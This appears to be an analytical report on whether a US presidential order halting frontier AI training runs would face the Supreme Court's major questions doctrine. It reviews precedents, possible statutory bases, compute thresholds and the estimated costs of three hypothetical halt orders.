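# Whether Halting Frontier AI Training Would Be a Major Question Under US Law

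## The doctrine, frontier AI training and three kinds of halt

The major questions doctrine is a rule US courts use to interpret statutes. When the president or a federal agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, the government must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court has used the rule against federal policies on power-plant emissions, evictions, workplace vaccination and student debt. It is less settled whether courts would apply the rule if a president ordered artificial intelligence (AI) developers to stop training their most capable models.

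Congress has passed no law on halting AI training, so a president who wanted a halt soon would have to base it on an older, more general statute. Courts are most likely to apply the doctrine to orders of that kind.

### How the doctrine works

The doctrine took its present form in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a Supreme Court case about carbon emissions from power plants. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, described the majority's method as a two-step inquiry. A court first asks whether the case is extraordinary, based on several significance factors: the economic and political importance of the power the government claims, its novelty and its fit with the statute. If the case is extraordinary, the government must point to "clear congressional authorization", meaning statutory language plain enough to show that Congress meant to grant that particular power. Otherwise, the court reads the statute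 as it would any other, from its words, context and structure.

Even if a halt is a major question, it could be lawful, because Congress might have clearly authorized it. If a court found the halt minor, the statute would still have to cover the order on an ordinary reading. In practice, though, whether the question is major often decides the case. The *West Virginia* majority accepted that the doctrine can defeat a reading that courts would ordinarily uphold. It also reviewed five earlier disputes in which the government's claim had failed, and granted that the claim had some textual basis in each.

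A further reason is that the same facts tend to count against the government twice. A case tends to look major when officials find a new and sweeping power in an old, vaguely worded provision, and such a provision is seldom clear enough to pass the authorization test. Kagan complained that the majority did not seriously discuss the meaning of the statute until page 27 of a 30-page opinion. The Cato Institute's *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers About Major Questions* similarly criticizes the Court for skimping on statutory analysis and putting the "is it major?" question first, leaving lower courts with little guidance. Lawyers fighting over a training halt could therefore expect to spend much of their effort on whether it is major.

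How much the doctrine adds to ordinary interpretation is now in some doubt. When the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. They did so in a plurality opinion, the leading opinion for a result when no majority agrees on the reasoning. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ronald Levin expects the doctrine to survive but to matter less than once seemed likely. However, *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, stresses that the plurality applied the doctrine to action by the president himself. By that reasoning, a halt ordered by the White House would not be exempt just because it came from the president.

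As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on a halt to AI training. The closest pending case is a private suit, described in Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on November 12 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Even a ruling for them would do little to clarify the major questions doctrine, since no federal official is claiming a power in that case. In August 2026, a judge ruled against the Trump administration over its attempt to cut Anthropic off from the federal government, but that dispute was decided on protected speech grounds, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration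 illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

Any forecast must therefore rely on cases about other industries. Two former Federal Communications Commission officials warned in Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) that the doctrine could undo federal AI rules, but conceded that nobody could know because the Court had left its standards vague. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path left for federal regulation of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

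### The statutes a president might use

A president can bind private companies by executive order only with power that comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, surveyed existing laws in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It looked at the tracking and licensing of advanced models, which is a wider subject than a halt, and concluded that existing powers could not support a complete system. Three statutes are still possible sources of authority for a partial one.

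The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Its strongest provisions allow the government to make companies put certain contracts ahead of others and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The institute sketched two ways to apply these provisions to AI. Officials could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet licensing conditions, or they could order a developer that doesn't meet them to prioritize work other than a dangerous model. It called this approach an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, since governments have normally used these powers to increase production. Lawfare reported that the Act's most recent extension ran through September 2026, so an order in December 2026 would depend on a further renewal.

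The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first identify an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and then declare a national emergency. A purely domestic project fits this scheme poorly. If an American company trains a model in an American data center for its own use, the government would have to identify both a foreign threat and a foreign interest. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that exemption covers the files that make up a trained model.

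Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department requires licenses for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The department can also act quickly against a single company by sending an is-informed letter, which notifies the company that it now needs a license for a specified export, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The institute thought that export rules could in theory cover the creation of models as well as their release. A halt would still need a link between the training and an export or other conduct that the rules restrict, such as support for foreign weapons programs.

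None of the three statutes has a provision on AI training. A government lawyer defending a halt would have to rely on their general language, which is why the halt's significance matters so much.

### Training, FLOP and compute thresholds

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input such as a question. Training is the computation that sets those weights. Developers run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, measure its errors, adjust the weights to reduce them, and repeat. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind. Frontier AI training means the computation that produces or substantially improves the most capable general-purpose models.

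Serving a model is separate from training it. Once the weights are fixed, the company runs the model to answer users' requests, which do not change the weights. A training halt would leave today's chatbots and coding agents in operation but prevent companies from building the next generation. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic instead restricted foreign nationals' access to two finished models. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the company responded by withdrawing them from all users. An order like that immediately takes existing products away from customers, whereas most of the harm from a training halt would be to investments and products still to come.

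The usual measure of a run's size is the total amount of arithmetic in it. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For the most common type of model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut their training text. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish that run in about 29 days.

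A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies. The best-known American example is the 10^26 operations in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. That threshold applied until the Commerce Department could write a more detailed definition, and it was much lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above these thresholds had to report to the government on their training, security and safety test results, but they did not need permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

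Existing laws use similar thresholds. California and New York each enacted a frontier AI law in 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. These laws impose obligations such as disclosure and risk management on developers of large models, so they offer a precedent for using a compute threshold but hardly any for ordering a halt.

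Regulators like compute thresholds because developers can estimate how much computation a run will use before it starts, and officials can check the figure afterwards. But computation is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Better algorithms let developers build powerful models with less computation, and such models may fall below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to exceed it. An order that stops every run above 10^26 operations could therefore cover more developers in its second year than in its first, without any change to its wording.

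### Three example orders

Much depends on exactly what a president orders. The rest of this report uses the three hypothetical orders below as test cases. They differ in whom they bind, what they stop and how long they last.

| Order | Who must obey | What must stop | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halt | All developers | Every training run above 10^26 operations | Until further notice |
| Threshold halt | All developers | Any run that would exceed a line set just above the largest run completed so far | 90 days |
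| Single-company halt | One named developer | One named run | Until a government review ends |

The general halt is the simplest to describe and by far the harshest. It has no end date, and it covers training runs as large as some that developers have already completed, so a company could not even repeat last year's runs with better data. Developers could still serve their existing models and train smaller ones.

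Under the threshold halt, work at today's scale continues. If the largest completed run had used 8 × 10^26 operations and the government set the threshold at 10^27, a developer could still train one or more models as large as any in existence. Only runs above the threshold would have to wait. The order would not affect a company with no such run planned in the next 90 days, but it could force a company in the middle of one to change its plans or leave an expensive cluster idle.

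The single-company halt resembles an is-informed letter in form, but it restricts training rather than an export. Competitors can keep training their models. The cost of the halt falls on one developer and on the investors, suppliers and customers who were counting on its model, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly officials finish their review.

The immediate effects of the three orders range from very large to fairly small, but a court may also consider how much power the government is claiming. In *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court looked at the "history and the breadth of the authority" that the agency had asserted. That authority includes everything the government's reading of the statute would let it do, which can be much more than the order before the court. If the Commerce Department claims it may stop one run because a statute allows it to stop any run it considers dangerous,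 it is asserting power over the whole industry, even though only one company has received an order. This distinction hardly matters for the general halt, which is sweeping on either measure, but it could decide the case for the threshold halt or the single-company halt.

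## How the Supreme Court decides that a question is major

The Supreme Court has no formula for the doctrine's first step, deciding whether a question is major. In *West Virginia*, it described the significance factors only in general terms and then pointed to examples. Anyone predicting how a court would treat a training halt has to work from those examples and look at what the justices counted in each.

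### What the Court counted in each case

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration argued that its authority over "drugs" and "devices" let it regulate tobacco products. For decades the agency had said that it lacked power over cigarettes, and Congress had rejected proposals to grant it. The Court observed that the agency was claiming control of an industry that made up "a significant portion of the American economy", but it set no threshold for what counts as significant.

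*King v. Burwell* (2015) concerned federal spending on tax credits for people who bought health insurance through federally run exchanges. The Internal Revenue Service had read the Affordable Care Act to allow these credits. At the time, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Court declined to defer because the credits involved billions of dollars a year and affected the price of insurance for millions of people. It interpreted the statute itself and still sided with the government. *In Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Louis Capozzi, 2025) describes *King* as a weaker version of the doctrine that only removed deference. That version has had little practical effect since the Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024.

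In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the number of people affected mattered. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's mandate would have required 84 million Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccine or take a weekly test at their own expense. The justices also found it telling that the agency had not used its workplace-safety powers for anything similar in half a century.

In *West Virginia*, later the same year, the Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule meant to cut coal's share of US electricity from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The EPA predicted from its own modeling that the rule would impose billions of dollars in compliance costs, close dozens of coal plants and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The government's Energy Information Administration projected that the rule would keep retail electricity prices 10% higher in many states and reduce GDP by at least $1 trillion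 by 2040.

However, the majority put all of these figures in the background part of its opinion and cited no dollar amount when it explained why the question was major. It relied on the agency's attempt to restructure the energy market, the obscurity of the provision, the agency's lack of expertise in managing the power grid, and Congress's repeated refusal to pass a similar program. The Court treated the question as major even though the rule never took effect and, as Justice Kagan pointed out in dissent, the power industry had met the rule's nationwide emissions target anyway through market forces alone. A judge reviewing a halt to AI training would likewise have to rely on forecasts, and the government could not count on escaping the doctrine by showing later that the order had cost little.

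In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Education Department tried to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. The Court cited an estimate that the plan would cost taxpayers between $469 billion and $519 billion, about ten times the economic impact of the eviction moratorium it had blocked in 2021. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive law firm and think tank, noted in a 2024 court brief that the justices also compared the cost with the government's annual discretionary spending of $1.7 trillion. The cost was nearly a third of that amount.

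| Case | Power the government claimed | Stakes | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Regulating tobacco products | "A significant portion of the American economy" | Size of an industry |
| *King v. Burwell* (2015) | Paying tax credits on federal insurance exchanges | Billions of dollars a year; insurance prices for millions of people | Public spending and effect on prices |
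| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Requiring vaccination or weekly testing | 84 million people | People covered |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Shifting electricity generation away from coal | Billions of dollars | Compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Canceling student debt | $430 billion; $469–519 billion | Debt canceled; cost to taxpayers |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | Imposing tariffs on imports from any country | $4 trillion; $15 trillion | Benefits the government expected |

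Of these cases, the government won only *King*. The stakes have no common unit, and the dollar figures measure different things. Compliance costs are what companies must spend to obey a rule, debt relief moves money from the Treasury to borrowers, and the tariff figures are gains that the government predicted for the country. *King* refers to spending each year, but the tariff opinion does not say how many years its trillions cover.

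The same policy can look far larger or smaller depending on which economic effect a judge measures. A judge describing the EPA's rule could cite the "billions" in compliance costs or the $1 trillion in lost GDP. In his concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited an industry estimate that consumers would pay over $200 billion more for electricity. For a halt to AI training, a judge could measure the cost of idle chips, the profits lost to delay, or the value of the products that customers would have to wait for.

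The Court has never set a minimum economic cost for a major question. The figure in *West Virginia* was "billions", so a halt could look economically significant even if it cost far less than student debt relief. But no majority has held that a few billion dollars would be enough without the other features of *West Virginia*.

### The comparison of stakes in *Learning Resources*

Chief Justice John Roberts compared several of these figures in *Learning Resources*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had used IEEPA to put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and then changed them repeatedly. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

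Roberts discussed the major questions doctrine in Part II-A-2 of the opinion. He began by recalling earlier cases in which the Court was skeptical of broad powers that rested on uncertain text.

He thought this skepticism applied especially strongly to tariffs, because they are taxes and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. When Congress has let presidents impose tariffs, it has used explicit words such as "duty" and set strict limits. One statute caps a temporary surcharge at 15% and 150 days. This argument would apply only loosely to a training halt, which raises no revenue. A challenger would have to argue more generally that Congress does not casually hand over the power to stop an industry's main research activity.

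Roberts's next points would apply more easily to a halt on AI training. On the government's reading of IEEPA, a president who declared an emergency could tax any product from any country at any rate. Courts could not review the declaration, and Congress would need a veto-proof majority to stop the president. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the half century since its passage. The nearest precedent was President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge, which lasted less than five months and applied to a limited set of goods. His administration defended it under an earlier statute only after importers sued.

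Roberts turned to economic and political significance only after this, and he took his figures from the government's brief. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, and had said that trade agreements reached in reliance on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts wrote that these stakes "dwarf those of other major questions cases". He compared them with the $430 billion in *Nebraska*, the nearly $50 billion in the eviction case and the billions in compliance costs in *West Virginia*.

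The government had cited the trillions of dollars at stake as a reason to uphold the tariffs, and Roberts treated them as evidence that Congress would have wanted to make the decision itself. Importers had actually paid much less. Levin, in The Regulatory Review, puts the amount at more than $200 billion, about half the debt at issue in *Nebraska*. Roberts's reasoning would give lawyers defending a training halt an awkward choice, because the more they stress that the order prevents a catastrophe, the more significant they make the question look.

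Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Part II-A-2, so lower courts do not have to follow it. Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough to show it.

More than three justices accept the doctrine. The three dissenters, Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, all joined the majority in *West Virginia*. On the doctrine, they disagreed with Roberts mainly about whether it applies to a foreign-affairs statute, so they might well apply it to a domestic order. *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, in which six justices relied on the doctrine, still bind the lower courts.

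### Two judges' lists of factors

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh have each tried to draw from the cases a list of signs that a question is major. Gorsuch gave his list in his *West Virginia* concurrence, which Alito joined. The first sign is that the issue has great political significance or that the country is earnestly debating it. He thought it especially revealing if Congress had rejected bills resembling the agency's policy. The second is that the agency seeks to control a significant portion of the economy or to require private parties to spend billions of dollars. He cited *King* for the spending requirement, although the spending there was on federal tax credits. The third is that the policy intrudes into an area that traditionally belongs to state law. He said the list might be incomplete.

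Kavanaugh wrote his list in 2017, when he was a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. That court had upheld the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rule, which required internet providers to carry all traffic on equal terms, and it refused to rehear the case. Dissenting from the refusal, Kavanaugh drew four factors from the Supreme Court's decisions:

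- how much money is at stake, both for the companies under the rule and for others it touches
- how strongly the rule affects the economy as a whole
- how many people feel its effects
- how closely Congress and the public have followed the issue.

He added that an agency's reliance on an old statute heightens the concern. When he applied the list, he found the rule clearly major. He called its financial impact "staggering" but gave no dollar figure. As evidence of congressional and public attention, he cited 13 bills introduced in Congress since 2006, some 4 million public comments and a public intervention by President Obama.

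Both lists include money and political controversy, but a court would look at different facts about a training halt depending on which list it used. Gorsuch's concern for state law could make the frontier AI statutes of California and New York relevant, since they regulate large training runs without stopping them. Kavanaugh considers how many people are affected. A halt would directly bind only a few developers, but it would also affect their suppliers and everyone who would have used the next models. In the net neutrality case he counted consumers as well as the regulated companies, which suggests that he would count these wider groups too.

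Gorsuch also differed from the *West Virginia* majority by considering the statute's age and the agency's past practice and expertise at the doctrine's second step, as clues to whether Congress had spoken clearly. The majority used much the same evidence at the first step, to show that the question was major.

Kavanaugh's dissent also distinguished between heavy and light regulation of the same industry. The commission had earlier read the same ambiguous statute to support only light regulation of internet service, and he did not consider that a major question. *Symmetry and (Network) Neutrality*, an essay published by the Michigan Law Review, drew on the dissent to suggest that at least one justice might apply the doctrine asymmetrically. Notice & Comment's *Judge Kavanaugh and “Weaponized Administrative Law”* discussed the same part of the dissent when President Trump nominated Kavanaugh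 to the Supreme Court in 2018. Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, a duty to report training runs could be an ordinary question even if a power to stop them were a major one.

### Whether every factor is required

The Court has not said whether a question can be major when only some of the factors are present. The Constitutional Accountability Center argues in a brief that the claimed power must both have vast economic and political significance and depart from what Congress apparently meant to grant. Signs of such a departure include a novel use of the statute, reliance on an obscure provision and a mismatch with the agency's expertise. The Center emphasizes that the Court in *West Virginia* joined the "history and the breadth" of the claimed authority to its "economic and political significance" with the word "and".

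It also relies on cases in which the government won despite high stakes, including a 2022 decision upholding a vaccine mandate for health workers and *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which held that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. The Center takes the 2007 case to mean that enormous stakes do not make a question major when an agency is doing its usual job. Kavanaugh explained the case differently in 2017. He thought a rule on vehicle emissions would presumably be major, but that the Court had found clear authorization for it in the statute. If he is right, the case is weak evidence on whether a question must meet all the factors to be major.

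Gorsuch's list reads more like a set of alternatives. He called his signs "triggers" and never said that a challenger must prove all of them. One of his examples was *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the attorney general tried to stop doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide. Gorsuch cited it for the national debate over the practice, not for any economic cost. He also rejected the idea, which he attributed to Kagan, that the doctrine applies only when an agency acts outside its expertise. His counterexamples were a workplace-safety agency regulating carcinogens at work and a tax agency administering tax credits.

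Levin leaves open whether a rule with vast consequences must also extend an agency's reach in a new direction for the doctrine to apply. In The Regulatory Review, he writes that the doctrine covers such rules "at least if—or perhaps especially if" they do. *Learning Resources* does not settle the question either. Roberts called the combination of novelty and breadth a "telling indication" against the tariffs, then wrote that their economic and political significance "likewise" gave reason to hesitate. That sounds cumulative, but every factor weighed against the tariffs, so he did not need to decide whether fewer would be enough.

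Each of the other cases in the table that the government lost also involved both high stakes and a surprising use of the statute. The safest reading is that high stakes alone do not make a question major if the agency is doing what Congress plainly set it up to do. It is less clear how high the stakes must be when the government's use of the statute is surprising.

This uncertainty matters most for small orders based on old statutes. If an order must meet both of the Center's requirements to be major, a single-company halt that affected little beyond one training run might not qualify, however novel it was. If courts instead weigh the factors together, extreme novelty could make up for a modest cost. The general halt would probably satisfy the economic requirement either way.

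### The dispute over whether the test is workable

Many critics think judges cannot apply such a test in a principled way. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Kagan accused the majority of rejecting the EPA's rule for being "just too new and too big a deal" without saying how far its decision constrained the agency. The majority responded that an answer would have been dicta, meaning remarks beyond what a court needs to decide a case. That position is reasonable, but it leaves officials unsure how much smaller a program must be to escape the doctrine, which the designers of a narrow training halt would need to know.

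Kagan also objected to treating newness as suspicious in itself. She argued that Congress writes broad statutes because it knows it can't foresee every problem and wants agencies to be able to respond to new and big ones. Gorsuch accepted that old statutes can sometimes cover new situations, but he thought that using a statute focused on one problem to solve a different one is a warning sign. Much would therefore depend on how a court described the halt. Officials would call it a new application of a law about national defense or foreign threats, and challengers would say the government was using such a law to regulate domestic research.

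Academic opinion is largely against the major questions doctrine. Capozzi calls the literature one-sided and cites a series of critical articles. By his account, Levin argued in 2024 that the doctrine lacks a basis in precedent, Mila Sohoni argued that the Court has not sufficiently justified it, and Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman argued that it will thwart what majorities want.

The Constitutional Accountability Center is more concerned that the test requires judges to assess politics and economics, which are outside their expertise, and to consider events long after Congress passed the statute. The objection has some force for AI, since it is odd that what companies spend on data centers in 2026 should affect what Congress authorized in 1977. Gorsuch answered a similar complaint about failed bills by saying that courts use this evidence only to decide whether a question is major, not to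 determine what the statute means. That distinction is a fine one, because whether a question is major often decides the case.

Even Kavanaugh admitted in 2017 that identifying a major rule has "a bit of a 'know it when you see it' quality", and that some cases would be close. But a test can be useful even if some cases are hard. Gorsuch thought the precedents already gave a good deal of guidance, and he found *West Virginia* relatively easy because every sign on his list was present. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine sparingly. Capozzi counts four cases in the few years before his article, although the Center complains that challengers now invoke it against almost any significant agency action.

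Capozzi regards case-by-case development as one of the doctrine's virtues. Courts' main alternative would be to strike down broad statutes as unconstitutional transfers of legislative power, which could unsettle decades of regulations that rest on them. The doctrine lets a court reject one surprising use of a statute and leave the rest of the statute in place. He also argues that Congress cannot easily correct an executive overreach on its own, because the president can veto a repeal.

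His argument justifies having some such doctrine more convincingly than it answers the complaint about predictability. Incremental rules become clearer as cases accumulate, but the cases decided so far leave wide gaps between the stakes they involved. A developer or an official can be fairly confident that an order costing hundreds of billions of dollars under an old and vague statute would be major. The cases are much less useful for judging a 90-day order whose cost depends on which companies are planning large training runs at the time.

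The disagreement would matter less if Barrett's approach prevailed. According to The Regulatory Review, she explained in *Learning Resources* that the version of the doctrine she supports simply applies ordinary interpretive methods. On that view, a judge would treat a question's significance as one part of the context and would not need to find the precise point at which the question becomes major. The larger the power the government claimed, the more clearly a reasonable reader would expect Congress to have granted it. Challengers to a halt would still want to prove large economic effects, but that would not by itself change the standard the government had to meet.

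The Court weighed such effects long before it named the doctrine. Capozzi traces the doctrine back to an 1897 case in which the Interstate Commerce Commission claimed the power to set railroad rates. The justices demanded clear and direct statutory language, found none, and ruled against the commission. To explain why the question was so important, they cited the millions of passengers and tons of freight that railroads carried each year and the billions of dollars invested in them.

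## Data-center spending and the cost of a halt

The justices who ruled on railroad rates in 1897 cited billions of dollars of investment. Lawyers challenging a training halt could cite far more, because four technology companies alone plan over $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, mainly on data centers and AI chips. Most of this money does not pay for frontier training, though, so the direct cost of obeying a halt would be much smaller than that total.

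### Capital expenditure and its effect on GDP

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects four technology companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending, compiled after the October earnings reports. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google's parent company Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent that quarter.

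Guidance for 2027 is still vague. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, barring a deliberate slowdown in the industry. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds Oracle to the group and projects more than $800 billion for 2026, about double the 2025 total.

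Data-center spending raises US output by much less than the amount spent. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. But when he simulated the boom with the Federal Reserve's economic model, he found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. The simulation counts only spending above the earlier trend and assumes that 75% of it goes to imports, which add to investment but not to US output. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 than its size suggested.

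Furman also estimated that if the boom ended and the related stock-market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, with nothing resembling a recession. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had little effect on productivity so far. A challenger to a halt would therefore prefer to cite the $840 billion, while the government would prefer to cite the 0.3%.

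Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks the growth of computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. The world total was just over 15 million in January, The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. About 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A president's order would be easiest to enforce in the United States.

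### How much of the spending pays for training

Lawyers could easily confuse three amounts: the size of the industry, the spending that depends on future training, and the direct cost of obeying a halt. The figures cited so far measure the size of the industry. They include ordinary cloud services and the chips that run finished models for customers, both of which would remain legal under a halt.

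Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI business) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or roughly 40% of the world total. OpenAI divided its computing power that year about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. From press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models and about $2.7 billion on serving them, which would put R&D at about 60% of the total. If the other developers had a similar split, R&D at all five used 20–25% of the world's AI computing power.

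Even that share includes much work besides large training runs. Developers test ideas on smaller models before a final run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D computation in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. Many of those experiments would fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. The runs that a general halt would stop may therefore use about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or less. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers are adding capacity faster than the rest of the industry, so the share could rise.

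### What a large training run costs

Developers seldom publish the cost of a single training run, but their computing budgets allow a rough estimate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, which implies that it budgeted about $17 billion for 2025. Its capacity grew from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million over 2025, averaging around 1 million. Dividing the 2025 budget by the hours those chips were available gives a little under $2 per chip-hour.

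At $2 an hour and the chip speed assumed earlier (4 × 10^14 useful operations a second), the cost of a run with 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

At the same price, a run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion and one of 5 × 10^27 about $7 billion. The larger sum is a seventh of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, so it is a plausible upper estimate for one run today. It would have been too high for some developers in 2025, since Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on all of its training that year. These figures exclude salaries and data.

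### The direct cost of each order

Three amounts determine the direct cost of a halt:

direct cost = work lost + idle capacity − capacity switched to other uses

Work lost is the computation that developers had already paid for on runs they must abandon. Idle capacity consists of the chips they had reserved for those runs and continue to pay for after the order. Separating the two avoids counting the same computation twice.

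AI developers would still have to pay for computing capacity during a halt. Cloud partners own nearly all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and the developers have committed to pay for it under long-term contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic would still owe this money if its customers left.

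This estimate of total spending assumes that the five developers' budgets are proportional to their chip use in December 2025. OpenAI's $50 billion then implies about $175 billion a year for the group. The method gives Anthropic $34 billion. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You used the company's third-quarter spending to calculate a somewhat higher annual rate of almost $40 billion. The high case doubles the total to $350 billion because OpenAI's budget has been tripling each year and Anthropic's has grown even faster.

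The other assumptions are rougher:

- **Large runs' share of the budget:** 10% in the low case, if developers devote half their computing power to R&D and a fifth of that to runs above 10^26 operations. In the high case it is 30%, from 60% on R&D and half of that on large runs.
- **Size and length of a run:** each run lasts 120 days and costs $1.4 billion in the low case and $7 billion in the high case.
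- **Capacity switched to other uses:** 80% in the low case and 20% in the high case for the general halt. For the other two orders the shares are 90% and 50%, because developers could also use the chips for permitted training or rent them to competitors.

This estimate covers the first year of the general halt and assumes that each of the five developers is halfway through one training run. In the low case, they lose 5 × $1.4 billion × ½, or $3.5 billion of work. The capacity they can no longer use for large runs costs 10% of $175 billion, or $17.5 billion, and they find other uses for all but $3.5 billion of it, so the total loss is $7 billion. In the high case, they lose $17.5 billion of work and can no longer use $105 billion of capacity for large runs. They find other uses for only $21 billion of that capacity, so the total loss is just over $100 billion.

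The threshold halt would have no direct cost if no developer planned a run above the threshold during the 90 days. The low case assumes one developer must postpone a $1.4 billion run. The capacity for that run costs $1.05 billion over 90 days, and the developer finds other uses for 90% of it. In the high case, the order interrupts a $7 billion run at each of the five developers. They can save the half-trained models and resume later, so they lose only a tenth of the $17.5 billion of completed work, or about $2 billion. The capacity for these runs costs $26 billion over 90 days, and the developers find other uses for half of it.

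The cost of halting a single company depends mostly on the length of the review. If a 30-day review delays a $1.4 billion run that has not begun, the developer pays $350 million for capacity during the review but can use nearly all of it for other work. In the high case, the review takes 120 days and the developer then abandons a half-finished $7 billion run. It loses $3.5 billion of work and pays $7 billion for capacity during the review, half of which it can use for other work.

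| Order | Case | Work lost | Idle capacity | Switched to other uses | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General halt, first year | Low | $3.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $14 billion | $7 billion |
| General halt, first year | High | $17.5 billion | $105 billion | $21 billion | About $100 billion |
| Threshold halt, 90 days | Low | None | $1.05 billion | $945 million | About $100 million |
| Threshold halt, 90 days | High | $2 billion | $26 billion | $13 billion | $15 billion |
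| Single-company halt, 30 days | Low | None | $350 million | $315 million | $35 million |
| Single-company halt, 120 days | High | $3.5 billion | $7 billion | $3.5 billion | $7 billion |

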